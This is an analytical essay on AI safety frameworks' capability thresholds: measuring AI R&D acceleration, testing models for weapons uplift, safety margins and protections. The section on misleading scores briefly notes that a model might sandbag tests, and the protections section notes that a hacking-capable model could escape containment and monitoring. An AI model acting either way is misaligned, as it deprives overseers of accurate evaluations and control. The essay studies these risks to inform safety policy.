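A company with a tripwire for vulnerability discovery can count the vulnerabilities a model finds. AI research has no similar unit to count, because its product is better AI models, and people disagree about how much better one model is than another. Developers have still written thresholds for AI research because speeding it up could make every other capability on Karnofsky's list arrive sooner.

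### Why speed could be dangerous in itself

In 2024, Karnofsky thought the leading AI teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. If a model could do their work, its developer could run so many copies that the effect might be like hiring hundreds of thousands more. Those copies would help build a better model, whose copies would do better research.

Whether this feedback loop speeds up or dies down depends on how much each generation of models accelerates research, and on how much harder the next generation is to build. Suppose the next generation takes 12 months, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before (both figures are invented). If every generation needs the same amount of research, the following ones take 8 months, then 5.3, then 3.6, and the total never exceeds 36 months, however many generations there are. But if each generation needs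 twice as much research as the last, the intervals grow from 12 months to 16 and then 21, so progress slows down even though AI is helping. Real limits, such as the supply of chips, would also stop the intervals in the first case from shrinking long before they got close to zero.

METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models at the fast end, in which many years of progress at the current rate happen in months. The danger is that other things would not speed up to match, so a company that had planned on two years to build defences against theft and jailbreaks might get three months. Karnofsky also worries that if training methods change quickly, the risk of models developing dangerous goals could rise quickly too. A lead of a few months over a rival could turn into an enormous lead in capability, which would reward whoever took the least care.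 The same acceleration could bring extreme benefits, and he expects developers to pursue it.

He has another reason for the tripwire that holds even if the feedback loop never takes off. Developers train their models to be good at AI research, the experiments give quick results, and little of the work is physical. Models will therefore probably automate AI research before they automate research in robotics or surveillance, so crossing this tripwire would be an early warning of automation in other fields.

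### Replacing the researchers or raising the pace

AI meets Karnofsky's tripwire if it satisfies either of two conditions. The first is that it can do all the tasks of the main research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, for a similar total cost. The second is that it dramatically accelerates progress compared with 2022–2024, and a note gives the figure for "dramatically". He includes the second condition because AI might never resemble a human researcher but could still speed up research just as much, through different abilities that complement people's.

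The companies' thresholds divide in much the same way.

| Threshold | AI replaces researchers | AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2024 | Does all the tasks of a top company's main research teams at similar total cost | Dramatic acceleration compared with 2022–2024, by any mechanism |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Fully substitutes for all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost "within a factor of 5" | Twice the baseline rate of progress in overall capabilities, plausibly due in substantial part to automation |
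| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | None | As much impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | An AI research scientist better than any human one | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable total cost | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

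Anthropic's threshold makes the first part easier to meet by allowing the AI to cost more than the staff. If a research staff costs $500 million a year, AI that does the same work for $2 billion would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Karnofsky's or Google DeepMind's. The allowance seems sensible because the price of running a given model has tended to fall quickly, and a company that waited until the AI was as cheap as its staff would have little time to prepare.

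The thresholds differ more on pace. A company whose rate of progress had tripled since 2024 would be well past Anthropic's multiple but well short of OpenAI's Critical one, and nobody could say whether it had met Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's High level doesn't mention pace, so a company could reach it by giving its researchers a very useful assistant, even if the extra work didn't make its models improve faster.

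Anthropic counts the rate as doubled if a single year brings the progress that two normal years would have brought. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, which multiply to a ninefold gain. Two such years bring 9 × 9, so a year at double the rate would bring a gain of 81 times, where a careless reader might have expected 18. The policy adds that making researchers twice as productive is a different thing, because doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double what comes out. (The company reworded the threshold in April 2026 to make that clear.)

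A company that tested only for full replacement could miss a large acceleration. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do the whole job.

### The choice of baseline

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its analysis, the best score of any model rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That is about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of a little under 8 points a year. The table compares the faster rate with three baselines that a company might reasonably choose.

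| Baseline | Points per year | 15 points a year as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 2022–2024, Karnofsky's period | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| After April 2024 | 15 | 1 |

The pace of progress had nearly doubled relative to the first baseline but hadn't increased relative to the last. Epoch AI's later figure of 14 points a year, with data up to September 2026, suggests the pace rose to a new level and stayed there. Karnofsky's baseline gives a multiple in between because the change happened during the period it covers. None of the three multiples shows how much of the change was due to AI.

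Anthropic's policy makes it harder to pick a convenient baseline. The rate of progress has to be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. But the baseline ends at the point when AI's help became significant, and someone still has to decide when that was. For example, including the fast progress of 2025 raises the threshold, and is justified only if AI hardly mattered before late that year.

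METR faced this choice in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let it examine internal data for about 11 weeks and interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's baseline begins almost exactly where Epoch AI's faster period does. If Anthropic's models had also sped up by 90 percent in 2024, their recent pace would be about 3.6 times their pace before that speedup. This estimate is rough because the two indexes differ, but it shows that whether progress crosses a threshold of 2 can depend on the years chosen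 for the baseline.

The result also depends on which models it includes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post summarising the assessment, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation the post gives for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated. A company that was behind and then catches up could double its own pace while the best models improve no faster than before. That doubling would matter for a commitment about the company's own preparations, but much less for one about the risk to society.

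An outsider with only public data could apply the tripwire correctly and still get the wrong answer, because unreleased models can change the estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement), points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate. That account no longer fits once the company's recent internal models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

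### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it had to guess how much AI had contributed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80 percent, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. If AI accounts for 50 percent, it would have raised the pace to 1.45 times the baseline.

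Neither figure would settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The policy requires a doubling of the pace for which it is "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. AI need not cause the whole doubling, but the trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. "Plausible" is a low bar, and probably a wise one, since a company that had to prove the cause could argue about it for years.

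Karnofsky's "by any mechanism" is looser, though it still requires AI to lead to the acceleration. Someone could go further and leave the cause out of the tripwire altogether. When the pace of progress doubles, safety teams have half as long to prepare for each new model, whether the reason is AI or a large investment in data centres. But acceleration caused by AI feeds back on itself, so the pace may double again, whereas acceleration caused by spending will level off when the money or the electricity runs out. So the cause matters a good deal for a promise to halt development, and very little for a promise to speed up safety testing.

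As AI spreads through a company, it gets harder to tell how much of the company's research progress is due to AI. The vulnerability tripwire could rely on a control group because a trial takes three months and the tasks are separable. Anthropic has no group of researchers who do the same work without AI, and nobody is likely to maintain one for a year, so the comparison has to be with a hypothetical version of the company.

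### What each measure misses

Companies can collect other figures much sooner than they can measure an overall rate of progress. The figures below all come from Anthropic, its staff or its data.

| Measure | Figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI wrote | Over 80 percent in May 2026 | Whether the code matters, and all the work that isn't coding |
| Share of AI research work that AI leads, under human supervision | 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February | How much the work contributes to better models; Anthropic used its own models for the ratings |
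| Speed-up on a fixed task | About 52 times | Everything without a clear score |
| Productivity as staff report it | About 12 times, for users of the best internal model | Errors in people's judgement of themselves |
| Growth in overall capabilities | About 1.9 times since October 2025 | The most recent research, and skills that benchmarks don't cover |

These figures range from 1.9 to 52 but don't necessarily conflict. In the fixed task, the model speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. If such work takes up half of a researcher's time and AI does it 52 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.96 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. A tool that does some tasks 52 times as fast would have to apply to about 93 percent of the job to make someone 12 times as productive.

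The same arithmetic applies to the 26 percent. If the work that AI leads took no time and AI gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because AI does help with the rest, but the index would have to reach 50 percent before AI-led work alone could double the pace.

The amount of code is also a poor guide because people write more of it when writing it takes less effort. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from how much more code the company produces. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on his post describes a workplace that can now test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

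Staff reports have the advantage of covering the whole job, but people are bad at judging their own speed. In its May review, METR gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey, citing the small sample, the way the company framed the questions, and earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and is twice what staff reported a few months earlier with the previous model, Claude Mythos 5. If people exaggerate by about the same amount each time, the change between the two surveys may be more informative than either number.

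Suppose, though, that the figure of 12 is right and applies to everyone. A 12-fold rise in productivity then went with a 1.9-fold rise in pace, which would mean that the pace grows roughly as productivity to the power 0.26. In that case, even Karnofsky's thousandfold increase in research staff would raise the pace only about sixfold. If productivity really rose only 4-fold, the power is 0.46, and the same increase in staff would raise the pace about 25-fold. Neither projection is reliable, because both extrapolate much too far from a single data point. But they show that a seemingly harmless error in a staff survey today can change a forecast of the feedback loop by a factor of four.

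The first four measures in the table are leading measures, which can rise before the models improve because they track the work that will produce the next models. Growth in capabilities is closest to what the tripwire is about, but it is a lagging measure because it reflects research that has already happened. It also covers only part of the danger. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration might be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade, and might not extend to messier work. A feedback loop with no people in it would need AI to be good at messy work such as choosing research questions and deciding which results to believe.

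### The delay before a rate is confirmed

Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles overnight and stays there. If the company compares the past year's progress with a normal year's, the multiple will be only 1.25 after three months and 1.5 after six. It won't reach 2 until a full year has passed, and by then the company will have made two years' worth of progress without the protections that the threshold requires.

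A gradual rise is harder to catch. If the pace climbs from 1 to 2 over the first year and keeps climbing at the same steady rate, the past year's average reaches 2 after 18 months, when the actual pace is already 2.5.

A shorter period gives an earlier but less reliable answer. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so a three-month window might contain only two of them. One unusually good model could then push the estimate over the threshold, and a disappointing one could hide a real acceleration.

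This problem is more serious for OpenAI's Critical level because its multiple is higher. OpenAI's example is a generation of improvement in four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations of models before it could use this part of the threshold to confirm the acceleration. OpenAI calls this part a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, which helps only if the company can recognise such a system when it has one.

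Anthropic's record in 2026 illustrates the delay. In February, Anthropic said that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August risk report said leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of ...". METR calculated that the figures in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. None of these methods can tell 1.97 from 2.03, so the statement was accurate but told readers very little. In September, Anthropic still had not found a sustained doubling.

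METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concludes that the models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed the threshold, although it agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The people with the best access to the data were still uncertain almost four months after 15 July.

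Anthropic's policy can avoid the delay because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. In a filing for its planned stock market listing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says the company does not consider that model to have met the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain.

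The two statements are compatible, as Zinner notes, but they reveal a problem with tripwires based on a rate of progress. An if-then commitment usually concerns what a particular model can do. A company's rate of progress depends on all the models it has built over several years, so there may be no single model to secure or withhold when the rate gets too high.

Relying on expectations removes much of the delay, and Anthropic used the word to declare the threshold met early instead of waiting for proof. In an earlier version of the filing, from 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. But a forecast is much harder to check than a measurement, and a company could put off a crossing just by forecasting slower progress. Anthropic doesn't say in the filing how much acceleration it expects, from which models,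 or when.

Outsiders have little else to go on, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that sharing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second concern is a good reason to hide research methods but a weaker reason to hide a forecast of overall scores, which would reveal to rivals that Anthropic expects to speed up but not how. If the company published such a forecast every quarter, with a range and a date, readers could compare it with the models that followed and learn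 how far to trust the next forecast.

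## Testing whether a model has reached the threshold

Most tripwires, unlike the one for the pace of AI research, concern a single model, which a company can test before release. But for chemical and biological weapons, nobody can safely run the test that would show conclusively whether a model has reached the threshold. Companies have to infer this from safer and easier tests. Failing those tests is much better evidence that a model is below the threshold than passing them is that it has reached it.

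### From the ideal experiment to the question set

In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky orders the possible tests for a weapons tripwire from the most informative to the most practical.

| Test | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal experiment | Ask amateurs to make and release a real weapon, some with the model and some without | Far too dangerous to run |
| Laboratory stand-in | Give amateurs harmless tasks that are about as hard as the real ones | Slow and expensive, and leaves out parts of a real project |
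| Human expert in the AI's role | Let one group of amateurs message an expert | Gives no direct evidence about any model |
| Question set | Ask the model questions about biology or chemistry | Much easier than guiding an amateur through a project |

A laboratory stand-in might use a pathogen that can't spread between people but is as difficult to work with as one that can. Researchers can save time by testing only the hardest steps. This kind of test is Karnofsky's main example of a limit eval, a term he uses only for tests that a developer could in principle run within a year or so.

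Trials in which a human expert advises amateurs show which steps the amateurs fail at and where advice helps. Researchers can then ask a model questions from these conversations, which might include a photograph of a failed experiment, and compare its answers with the expert's. The trials also test the threat model. If amateurs still fail with an expert's advice, lack of advice probably isn't what stops them, and an AI adviser would be less dangerous than was assumed when the tripwire was set.

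Proxy tests are easier prerequisites for a limit eval, and they are usually sets of questions. A company can run these on every new model in a few hours or days, which it could not do with a laboratory trial.

Other tripwires need different limit evals. For state cyber operations, Karnofsky would give the model to people as skilled as the staff of a moderately resourced programme, to use in attempting very difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to take part. The attackers would take no sensitive data and would report how they got in. For AI research, he would give the model tasks from researchers' ordinary work, but some of that work takes months and a lot of computing power to judge, and by then the company may have a newer model.

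### What a pass and a fail are worth

A company learns more from a fail than from a pass, as some invented figures show. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has the tripwire capability, and that 95 percent of models with the capability would pass a given test. How much the company learns from the result depends on how many models without the capability would also pass.

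| Test | Models without the capability that pass | Chance of the capability after a fail | Chance of the capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set, while models are weak | 50% | 1% | 17% |
| The same question set, once models have improved | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| Limit eval | 20% | 0.7% | 35% |

The question set is reassuring while models are weak, because a fail cuts the chance that the model has the capability from 10 percent to 1 percent. Once nearly every model passes, a pass barely changes the company's initial estimate. A pass on the limit eval is stronger evidence, but in this example the model still probably lacks the capability. Karnofsky would have the developer act at that point because no harder test is available.

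By 2025 companies were getting mixed results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compared the model with human experts on several sets of questions about laboratory work.

| Question set | Expert scores | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in virology experiments | 40% on average | Above the average |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% by consensus | Between the two |
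| Correcting errors in published protocols, without multiple choice | 42% for the median expert; 54% by consensus | Below both |

An amateur might get a lot of useful help from an adviser somewhat worse than a typical PhD scientist. A pass mark below the median expert's score at correcting protocols would therefore be easier to defend than one equal to it, and ChatGPT agent might have met the lower mark. If a model had to match the median expert before it could help an amateur, the last result alone would show that ChatGPT agent was below the tripwire.

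Passing a test can also stop being a prerequisite when models gain new tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model for OpenAI, found it about as good as the earlier model o3 on most tasks, but better when it could search for and combine many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. A model that can look things up needs less memorised knowledge, so failure to answer questions from memory is less reassuring than it used to be.

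### A trial with 153 novices

The published trial closest to the ideal experiment is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The AI group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

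The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants received goals and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the methods themselves. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than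 the planned comparison.

Suppose a company had set its tripwire at an uplift of 2, meaning that the model doubles an amateur's chance of success at such a task. The best estimate is below 2, but 2 is well inside the interval. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 percent chance that the true uplift was above 2. Given these data, a company that acts only when the best estimate reaches the tripwire would do nothing, while one that acts unless the whole interval is below the tripwire would have to add protections. A tripwire with a number therefore also needs a rule about uncertainty.

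The results are also too imprecise to show whether the success rate is above or below Karnofsky's example figure of 10 percent. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 percent. The tasks left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, including getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a success rate clearly above 10 percent would not have shown that the models had crossed his tripwire.

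The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had a 36 percent chance of detecting it. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent would take roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey predicted that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. A company that relied on these forecasts would have calculated an uplift of 2.25 and concluded that the models had crossed a tripwire of 2.

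AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. With more time, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

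Whether a model crosses a tripwire of 2 can depend on the kind of test a company uses. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the laboratory trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Computer tasks leave out the manual work where novices often fail, so they probably give a poor estimate of uplift in the laboratory, but they may give a good estimate of uplift in a project's planning stages.

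Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The models have also improved since then. The trial is good evidence that AI had not made this work easy for typical novices by mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about what a practised user could do with a model from late 2026.

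### How large a safety margin has to be

A safety margin is the buffer between the trigger for action and the tripwire. It has to leave a company enough time to build the protections, so its size depends on how fast capability grows, how often the company tests, and how long the protections take to build.

Suppose capability doubles every 4 months, the company tests every 3 months, and the protections take 6 months to build. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test, so nobody notices the crossing for 3 months. The protections are ready 6 months after that. Capability has then grown for 9 months, or 2.25 doublings, which multiplies it by 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. To have the protections ready in time, the company must start when capability is at

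2^(−9/4) ≈ 0.21

of the tripwire level, or about a fifth. In general, the fraction is 2^(−(t + b)/d), where t is the time between tests, b is the time it takes to build the protections, and d is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to build protections | Start at this share of the tripwire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | 21% |
| 7 months | 3 months | 6 months | 41% |
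| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | 30% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 12 months | 7% |
| 4 months | 3 months | None; protections are ready | 59% |

Monthly tests help only a little, because most of the delay comes from building the protections. Having the protections ready in advance nearly triples the level at which the company has to act. Time spent running the tests also adds to the delay, so a two-month laboratory trial would lower the figure in the first row from 21 percent to 15.

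When a tripwire is a multiple of a baseline, it is more sensible to apply the fraction to the increase over the baseline than to the whole tripwire. For a tripwire of 5, 21 percent of the whole is about 1, which is the baseline itself, so a company would have to act before AI had any effect. The increase is 4, and 21 percent of that is 0.84, so action would instead start at 1.84. A tripwire of 2 would require action at 1.21, which is lower than Hong and colleagues' best estimate of 1.42. On these assumptions, a company with that tripwire should already have started work on protections by the time of the trial.

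However, a laboratory trial would need about 5,500 people in each group to reliably detect an uplift of 1.21 from a baseline success rate of 6.6 percent, which is too many to be practical. Companies that want a large margin therefore have to rely on cheap proxy tests such as question sets, and nobody has established what score on those corresponds to an uplift of 1.21 in the laboratory.

Anthropic's 2023 policy measured its margin in effective compute instead of model capabilities. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold margin, so that training could continue while it ran the tests. The margin didn't include time to build protections, because the policy required a pause if they weren't ready. A company needs the full margin unless it really would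 pause, in which case it can use a smaller one, as in the last row of the table.

One objection to all such margins is that they only move the point at which a company has to decide. A company with a trigger at 1.84 still has to decide whether its model has reached 1.84, and its tests are no more certain there than at 5. It may also have to decide whether to start training a model that has a 10 percent chance of crossing the trigger. A second margin below the first would raise the same questions at a lower number.

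The objection is right about the uncertainty, but missing the early trigger is less serious than missing the tripwire. A company that misses the trigger at one test may finish its protections three months late, which it can make up for by delaying a release, whereas a company that misses the tripwire may already have put a dangerous model in public use. The early trigger has a political weakness, since anyone who wants to ignore it can truthfully say that the model isn't dangerous yet.

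A more serious problem is that a margin works only if warning signs appear well before the danger. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) see little reason to expect this. Capability could grow faster than expected. If it doubled every 2 months instead of 4, the margin in the first row would last four and a half months. After the wait for a test, only six weeks might remain to build protections that take six months. A single advance could also produce the warning sign and the dangerous capability together, leaving no time to build protections.

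### How scores mislead

Test scores are often too low because testers haven't got the best performance out of the model, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of flaws of a certain type. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

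That is a 14-fold increase with no new training. If danger rose in proportion to the score, the increase would be about three times a 4.8-fold safety margin. Danger probably doesn't track the score that closely, but a company relying on the 5 percent figure would have badly underestimated its model.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show what a model can do but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. For misuse, they accept that testers could in principle get around this by drawing out the model's abilities better than attackers can. Testers have some advantages, such as being able to use versions of the model that don't refuse requests and to train it further on the dangerous task. This may be enough to stay ahead of amateurs but is less likely to be enough against a state. The advantages largely disappear if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

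Even careful testers can accidentally underestimate a model. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed, and the model began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. Its scores on two question sets fell below o3's. OpenAI tried several ways to draw out the model's abilities and still described its results as a lower bound on those abilities.

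Leaked answers cause the opposite error by inflating a model's score. A model may have seen the questions in its training data, or it may find the answers online during the test. On the protocol questions, OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43 percent for o3, just above the median expert's 42. After the company did more to remove leaked answers, o3's score fell below the median expert's. If the tripwire had been the median expert's score, o3 would have crossed it and then fallen back below it without any change in the model. Private question sets reduce this risk, but outsiders then can't check the questions.

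A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which would make it look safer than it is.

Tests can also become too easy as models improve. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, said in an early 2025 call for research proposals that models had reached or nearly reached the top scores on some relevant tests. It wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could do serious harm. Such tests would probably need tasks that take leading experts days or longer. They would also be expensive to build and could quickly become obsolete at the current pace of progress.

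When a company replaces an easy test with a harder one, it can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones. After OpenAI introduced a harder set of hacking challenges in 2025, models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower than on the old set, so the company had to retest its earlier models before it could compare them with the new one. If a tripwire depends on growth over time, a company would need to run the old and new tests side by side for a while. Otherwise, it could take lower scores on the harder test as a sign that the model is weaker.

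### Acting when nobody can rule the capability out

Tests become less conclusive as a model nears the threshold, so some companies add protections when they can no longer show that the model is safely below it. Anthropic's policy included this rule when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The stricter protections, called ASL-3, applied to models that had reached the threshold and to models that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it.

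In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed those protections. It could no longer rule out the need, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related proxy tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could rule out the need for Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

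Anthropic also noted that models take longer to judge as they get closer to the threshold. Statistics alone would cause this, because it takes a much larger trial to tell an uplift of 1.9 from 2 than to tell 1 from 2. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could use Opus 4. The results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision, and still did not rule out a doubling. If Anthropic had waited for these results, the model would have spent those nine months either unreleased or without the stricter protections.

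OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, partly because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and it thought that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together push a model over it. The seven experts who tried the model for OpenAI thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience. They also thought that beginners would still need practical skills and that some of the model's mistakes could set a user back by months. According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking as High for the same reason.

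The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the best access to the model and the most to gain from releasing it. It also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, since a better test might show that the protections are unnecessary. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections on Opus 4 if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any capable model, because Karnofsky is probably right that nobody will ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. A company has to decide how small the remaining chance must be. One way is to compare the cost of protections, C, with the expected loss they would prevent if the model does have the capability, L. Protections are worth adding when the chance of the capability is greater than C/L. The laboratory trial left about a 13 percent chance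 that uplift was above 2. That is enough to justify protections if L is ten times C, which makes the cutoff 10 percent, but not if L is only five times C, which makes it 20 percent.

A company that publishes no such cutoff can still claim to follow the rule while deciding case by case how much doubt to ignore. It could also run a weak test and, when the model fails, announce that it has ruled the capability out. Outsiders can detect a weak test only if they know how hard the testers tried, including which version of the model they used, what tools it had, and how many attempts they gave it.

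## Deciding what happens when a threshold is reached

Once a company concludes that its model has reached a threshold, or that it can't rule this out, it has to carry out the "then" half of its commitment. Safeguards against misuse have to work by the day users get the model. Security for the weights has to work much earlier, because a thief can copy them as soon as they exist, even if the company never releases the model. In the weapons example from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky therefore set one condition for deploying a model and another for storing it.

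### Which protections go with which threshold

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed release at a risk score of "medium" or lower and further development at "high" or lower. Each score reflected both what a model could do and how well OpenAI had guarded it. A model with expert knowledge of weapons and good filters might score "medium", but someone who stole it could remove the filters and use that knowledge. To address this, the framework separately required OpenAI to protect the weights of any model with "high" capabilities.

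The version of April 2025 judges capability alone and then lists the protections that each level requires.

| Threshold | While OpenAI develops and stores the model | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Security that meets the High standard | Safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard |
| Cybersecurity, High | The same security; before large-scale internal use, safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself | The same misuse safeguards |
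| AI self-improvement, High | The same security | None listed |
| Critical, in any of the three | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

The differences between the rows mostly follow from the threat models. A model that can advise on weapons is dangerous in the hands of users and thieves. A model that is good at hacking could also escape the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it, so it needs safeguards before the company's own staff use it widely. With AI self-improvement, the company is the main user, and blocking customers would not slow its research. But some customers are also AI developers, and a product that speeds up their research could contribute to the same danger, so the empty cell in the table may be a gap.

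OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report to show that its protections are good enough. Its staff list the ways that a release could lead to severe harm, choose a protection for each, and decide how to measure that protection and what result would be sufficient. For harm by malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For harm by the model itself, it might argue that the model can't act alone, that it follows instructions reliably, or that it has no access to anything it could damage.

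The "then" half of the commitment also has thresholds, but OpenAI doesn't set them in its framework and describes the example safeguards there as illustrative. Outsiders can tell what kind of argument the company has to make but not how strong it has to be. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

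### Restricting access, withholding release and stopping development

If the protections aren't good enough for a full release, a company can restrict who can use the model, withhold it from everyone outside the company, or stop developing it. The right choice depends on where the harm would come from.

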